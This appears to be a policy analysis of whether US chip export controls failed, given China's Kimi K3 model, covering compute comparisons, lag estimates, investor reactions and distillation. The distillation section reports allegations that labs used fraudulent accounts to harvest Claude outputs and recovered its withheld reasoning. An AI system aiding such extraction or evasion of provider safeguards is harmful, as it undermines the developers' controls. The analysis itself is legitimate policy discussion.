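The argument that the controls have failed is that Washington restricted chip sales to keep China behind in AI, and a Chinese company has nearly caught up anyway. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued after the launch that the controls assume computing power determines how capable a model is, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. K3 seems to contradict that assumption. Brookings had gone further after DeepSeek's success in 2025, arguing that the controls might be speeding up China's progress.

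Whether the controls failed depends on their aim. If they were meant to prevent China from ever building a model like K3, they failed. If they were meant to slow China down, we would need to know how good Chinese models would be without the controls to judge whether they worked, and nobody can observe that.

What the case shows also depends on how Alibaba got the chips. H800s fit the public evidence well, and they were legal to sell in China until October 2023. If Alibaba bought them then, K3 mainly shows that the first version of the rules was too loose, since the H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100. If the chips were smuggled H200s, the case would show that the government can't enforce its rules. If Alibaba rented the chips from a foreign owner, it would show that the rules covered the wrong activity, because until November 2026 they restricted sales much more than remote use. Dylan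 Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, told readers in July that part of the restrictions was pointless because chips were so easy to rent abroad.

The same argument was made over DeepSeek. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) blamed gaps in the early rules, smuggling, and slow updates that gave Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* also traced part of DeepSeek's success to earlier failures of the controls, but concluded that the controls could still work if the US prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei from offering a good alternative to Nvidia. Chips last for years, so a mistake made in 2022 can still affect a model released in 2026.

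The US government's decision in January 2026 to allow some H200 sales to China can't explain how Moonshot got the chips to train K3, because, according to Brookings, Chinese companies hadn't bought any H200s by mid-May.

The sophistication of China's models is also only one of three measures of the controls that Miller (2025) proposes in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*. The others are how well China makes its own chips and how much of the AI infrastructure market it has. K3 is evidence of progress on models, but the case looks worse for China on the other two measures, because Moonshot reportedly relied on American chips and couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay for K3.

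### Are the controls working?

A week before K3 came out, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". An Asia Society essay makes a broader case for the controls, arguing that critics exaggerate how quickly and how well Chinese companies are replacing American technology. On this view, K3 is impressive but late and hard to serve, as one would expect from a talented company with too few chips.

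The difference in chips is large. The table converts the sizes of some American clusters into H200 equivalents, based on peak 16-bit speed. Elon Musk gave the figures for Colossus 1 in July 2025, and Amazon gave those for Project Rainier, which it built for Anthropic. In May 2025, the Financial Times reported the plan for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

| Cluster | Chips | Equivalent in H200s | Multiple of Alibaba's |
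|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, July 2026, if H200s or H800s | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 |
| xAI's Colossus 1, July 2025 | 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 GB200s | 276,000 | 14 |
| Project Rainier, October 2025 | Nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 | 337,000 | 17 |
| Abilene, planned for mid-2026 | 400,000 GB200s | 1,010,000 | 51 |

The first two American figures are from 2025, so they probably understate what xAI and Anthropic had when K3 came out. The Abilene figure is a plan and may overstate what was running by then. If OpenAI did have 400,000 GB200s working together, it could repeat a pretraining run that takes the Alibaba cluster 31 days in about 15 hours.

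The comparison leaves out the chips Moonshot had besides Alibaba's. If the 20,000 were only a quarter of its total, Abilene would be about 13 times as powerful as everything Moonshot had. But if all of Alibaba's chips were H20s, the multiples in the table would be almost seven times higher.

K3's lag behind the American models was much smaller than the difference in chips might suggest:

- Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, thought K3 matched the best public models from the first quarter of 2026 at coding. That would put it roughly four to six months behind.
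- A preliminary, unofficial result on Epoch AI's capabilities index put it about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but ahead of Google.
- The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind, which suggests that Moonshot had caught up more in the later stages.

These estimates all date from around the launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days later and overtook K3 again. Before K3, Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models on narrow hacking tasks, down from six to ten a year earlier. The shorter lag counts against the view that the controls are working, because the lag should grow as old chips become less useful. But hacking tasks are only one kind of test, and AI has been advancing faster, so a month now represents more progress than it used to.

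A lag could also have causes other than the controls. The Financial Times put the cost of Abilene's chips at about $40 billion, while Moonshot raised $5.5 billion in its May and July funding rounds. Moonshot couldn't have bought a cluster like that even if the US had allowed it. The controls probably matter more for Alibaba, which has the money to buy many more chips. Having plenty of chips also doesn't guarantee a good model. The Decoder cites a Bloomberg report that Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro for months because the model was missing its performance targets, especially in coding.

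The claim that Moonshot relies on an older generation of chips is also uncertain, since it reportedly used some Blackwells for K3 as well.

Better evidence for the controls comes from The Information, which reported that Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal for Blackwell chips in the same week of November 2026 that Washington announced the new rule on remote access. The rule seems to have denied Moonshot those chips. It came too late to affect K3, but the episode suggests that well-targeted controls can limit what Moonshot trains next.

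### How much does K3 owe to Claude?

Distillation can save a company a lot of computing. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a hard task many times before it finds a solution worth learning from. A company that collects good solutions from Claude can skip much of that search. Claude also generates those solutions on American companies' chips, so restricting chip sales to China does not prevent distillation.

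Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in his July post of covertly copying Claude Fable 5 to build K3 (Digital Journal, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). He gave no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The two models were also released so close together that AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had had time to use those outputs.

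Fable 5 probably had little effect on K3's pretraining because the interval was so short. Suppose Moonshot spent 31 days on pretraining and another 25 on reinforcement learning, as in the earlier estimates for 20,000 H200s. To announce K3 on 16 July, it would have had to start pretraining by about 21 May and finish it by about 21 June, even with no time for testing. Anything it collected from Fable 5 after pretraining ended could only have gone into the later stages.

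Those stages need much less data, so even a few weeks could have been enough. Training K3 on 10 billion tokens of Claude's answers would take 20,000 H200s about 15 minutes. Collecting and checking the answers would take much longer.

Anthropic has published more detailed accusations than Kratsios has. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. About 3.4 million of these were Moonshot's. In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for five of them, and the last column converts these figures into daily averages.

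| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

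Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Moonshot sometimes answered its own customers with Claude, forwarding almost 300,000 requests over ten days and presenting the replies as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of finding a way to recover Claude's hidden reasoning, the step-by-step working that Anthropic normally withholds. That reasoning is especially valuable for training because it includes the method as well as the answer.

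Anthropic is well placed to count the exchanges because it can see its own traffic, but it is less able to tell what Moonshot did with them, and it has a commercial interest in portraying a competitor's model as a copy. Its findings give only limited support to Kratsios's claim about Fable. The campaigns it describes mainly targeted its Opus models, which received most of the forwarded requests. Anthropic mentions one distillation case involving Fable, but its summary doesn't name the company responsible.

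On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader accusation in a joint advisory naming Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies put the amount taken since 2024 at billions of tokens.

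Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations as having no basis in fact or law. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3, according to Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), objects that Anthropic uses "distillation attack" for three separate things: breaking its terms of service, creating fake accounts, and secretly forwarding users' requests. The commentary sees this as an attempt to get distillation banned by law. Its objection is fair, at least for the question here, because fake accounts may be fraud but are not evidence of how much K3 improved.

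Moonshot's 23 million exchanges were probably too few for distillation to have replaced most of K3's training. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 46 billion tokens, or about 0.15% of a 30-trillion-token pretraining run. But a small amount of good data can make a big difference in the later stages of training. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large improvements with fewer exchanges than the labs collected.

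But Alibaba collected more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot over the same three months, and K3 still beat the Qwen models available at the time. If copying Claude were the main reason for K3's success, we might have expected Qwen to beat K3. The two companies may have collected different kinds of exchanges or used them differently, so this is only suggestive.

Taboga gives a more theoretical reason for doubt. A model that imitates another sees mostly good steps in training, so it doesn't learn what to do after making a mistake. If it has a small chance ε of going wrong at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of going wrong at least once in T steps is:

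**1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ**

If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. Reinforcement learning helps because the model practises on its own mistakes. K3 did well on long tasks, and Moonshot ran a lot of reinforcement learning, so its own training probably contributed a lot. Still, a company can first train a model on Claude's solutions and then use reinforcement learning to improve on them.

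Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Even Kratsios had made a more limited claim in an April memo, writing that copying doesn't reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Distillation probably made K3 better and saved Moonshot some computing, but there is no public evidence that K3 would have been far behind without it.

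### Did better methods replace chips?

Somaia thinks that scarcity forced Moonshot to find better methods and that a small lab with good judgement can "compress the compute" needed for a frontier model. Patel similarly credits Moonshot's small, talented team with making up for much of its chip shortage. Moonshot's claim that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to train as K2 supports this view.

However, better methods also help companies with more chips. If every company becomes 2.5 times as efficient, one with 14 times as much computing power as another keeps the same advantage. American labs can also copy the many methods Moonshot publishes, but they keep most of their own secret. Moonshot gains on them only if its methods improve faster than theirs. Techniques that reduce network traffic are a partial exception, because they help more on old chips with slow connections than on Blackwell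 racks.

A simple calculation shows how much there is to explain. Let "effective compute" mean computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose the leading companies' effective compute grows tenfold each year, and a model's quality depends only on how much its developer has. Then a company's lag is:

**lag in years = log₁₀(leaders' effective compute ÷ company's effective compute)**

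The multiples of 14 and 17 for Colossus 1 and Project Rainier would imply that Moonshot was 14 or 15 months behind. A six-month lag corresponds to a multiple of only about three, which leaves a factor of four or five to explain.

Better methods, Claude's outputs or chips from other suppliers could account for some of this difference. American companies also divide their clusters among several models, experiments and hundreds of millions of users. The tenfold growth rate is only an illustration, and faster growth would leave less to explain. But the calculation shows why nobody should attribute the whole difference to Moonshot's methods.

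K3 is also less efficient in use than in training. Taboga notes that it generated about 130 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests, while the median model generated 63 million. It produced 33 tokens per second, less than half the speed of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, although K3's price per output token was half of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Moonshot may have reduced the number of chips it needs for training, but it still needs many to answer users.

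Better training methods pose a different problem if the US wants to keep Chinese AI models from reaching a particular level of ability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack without help. A constant American lead doesn't prevent that. As methods improve, training a model to a given level requires less computing power, so a company with a fixed number of chips will eventually reach that level. Chip controls can delay this, which gives governments and companies more time to prepare.

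### How did investors react?

If investors had believed that better methods were replacing chips, they should have sold chipmakers' shares above all. They had done so in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a model it claimed to have trained very cheaply. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares the two episodes:

| Share or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
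|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip stocks | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |

The Nasdaq 100 fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but in July 2026 shares in Moonshot's Chinese competitors did much worse than chipmakers' shares. Taboga argues that R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, while K3 introduced another strong competitor at prices closer to American ones. Zhipu had the most to lose because it had offered the best open-weight model until then. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which have many other businesses, barely moved.

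This fits the figures better than the idea that K3 made investors give up on computing power. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) cites analysts who also expected demand for computing power to keep growing. Demand had kept growing after R1, with Nvidia's quarterly revenue rising from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper AI can increase demand for chips if people use much more of it.

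The share prices are weak evidence, though. Companies were reporting earnings, chip stocks were already falling, and the conflict between the US and Iran had flared up again. Taboga doesn't try to separate K3's effect from these events. Investors also didn't know about the Alibaba cluster until two weeks later, so we can't learn much from their reaction about whether the export controls were working.

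### Which facts would settle the argument?

The most useful missing facts are the type of chips in the Alibaba cluster and how and when Alibaba got them, because they would show whether to blame the early rules, their enforcement or the freedom to rent chips abroad. The number of Blackwell chips also matters, because several thousand would mean that the controls hadn't kept Moonshot on older hardware, while a few hundred would make little difference to the argument.

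Outsiders need to know how many tokens K3 was trained on to judge Moonshot's methods, because they could then compare its training computation with that of other models of similar quality. They would also need to know how much of Claude's output Moonshot used, and at which stage, to judge the effect of distillation. Moonshot could measure that effect by training two small models, one with Claude's output and one without, but it has little reason to publish the result.

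Moonshot's next models may partly answer this question. The US restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, and Anthropic reported in October that its new safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes. If Kimi K4 is as close to the American models as K3 was, it will be harder to argue that Moonshot depends on either foreign chips or Claude. If K4 falls further behind, both the controls and the safeguards could be responsible, and their effects will be hard to separate because they came within weeks of each other.
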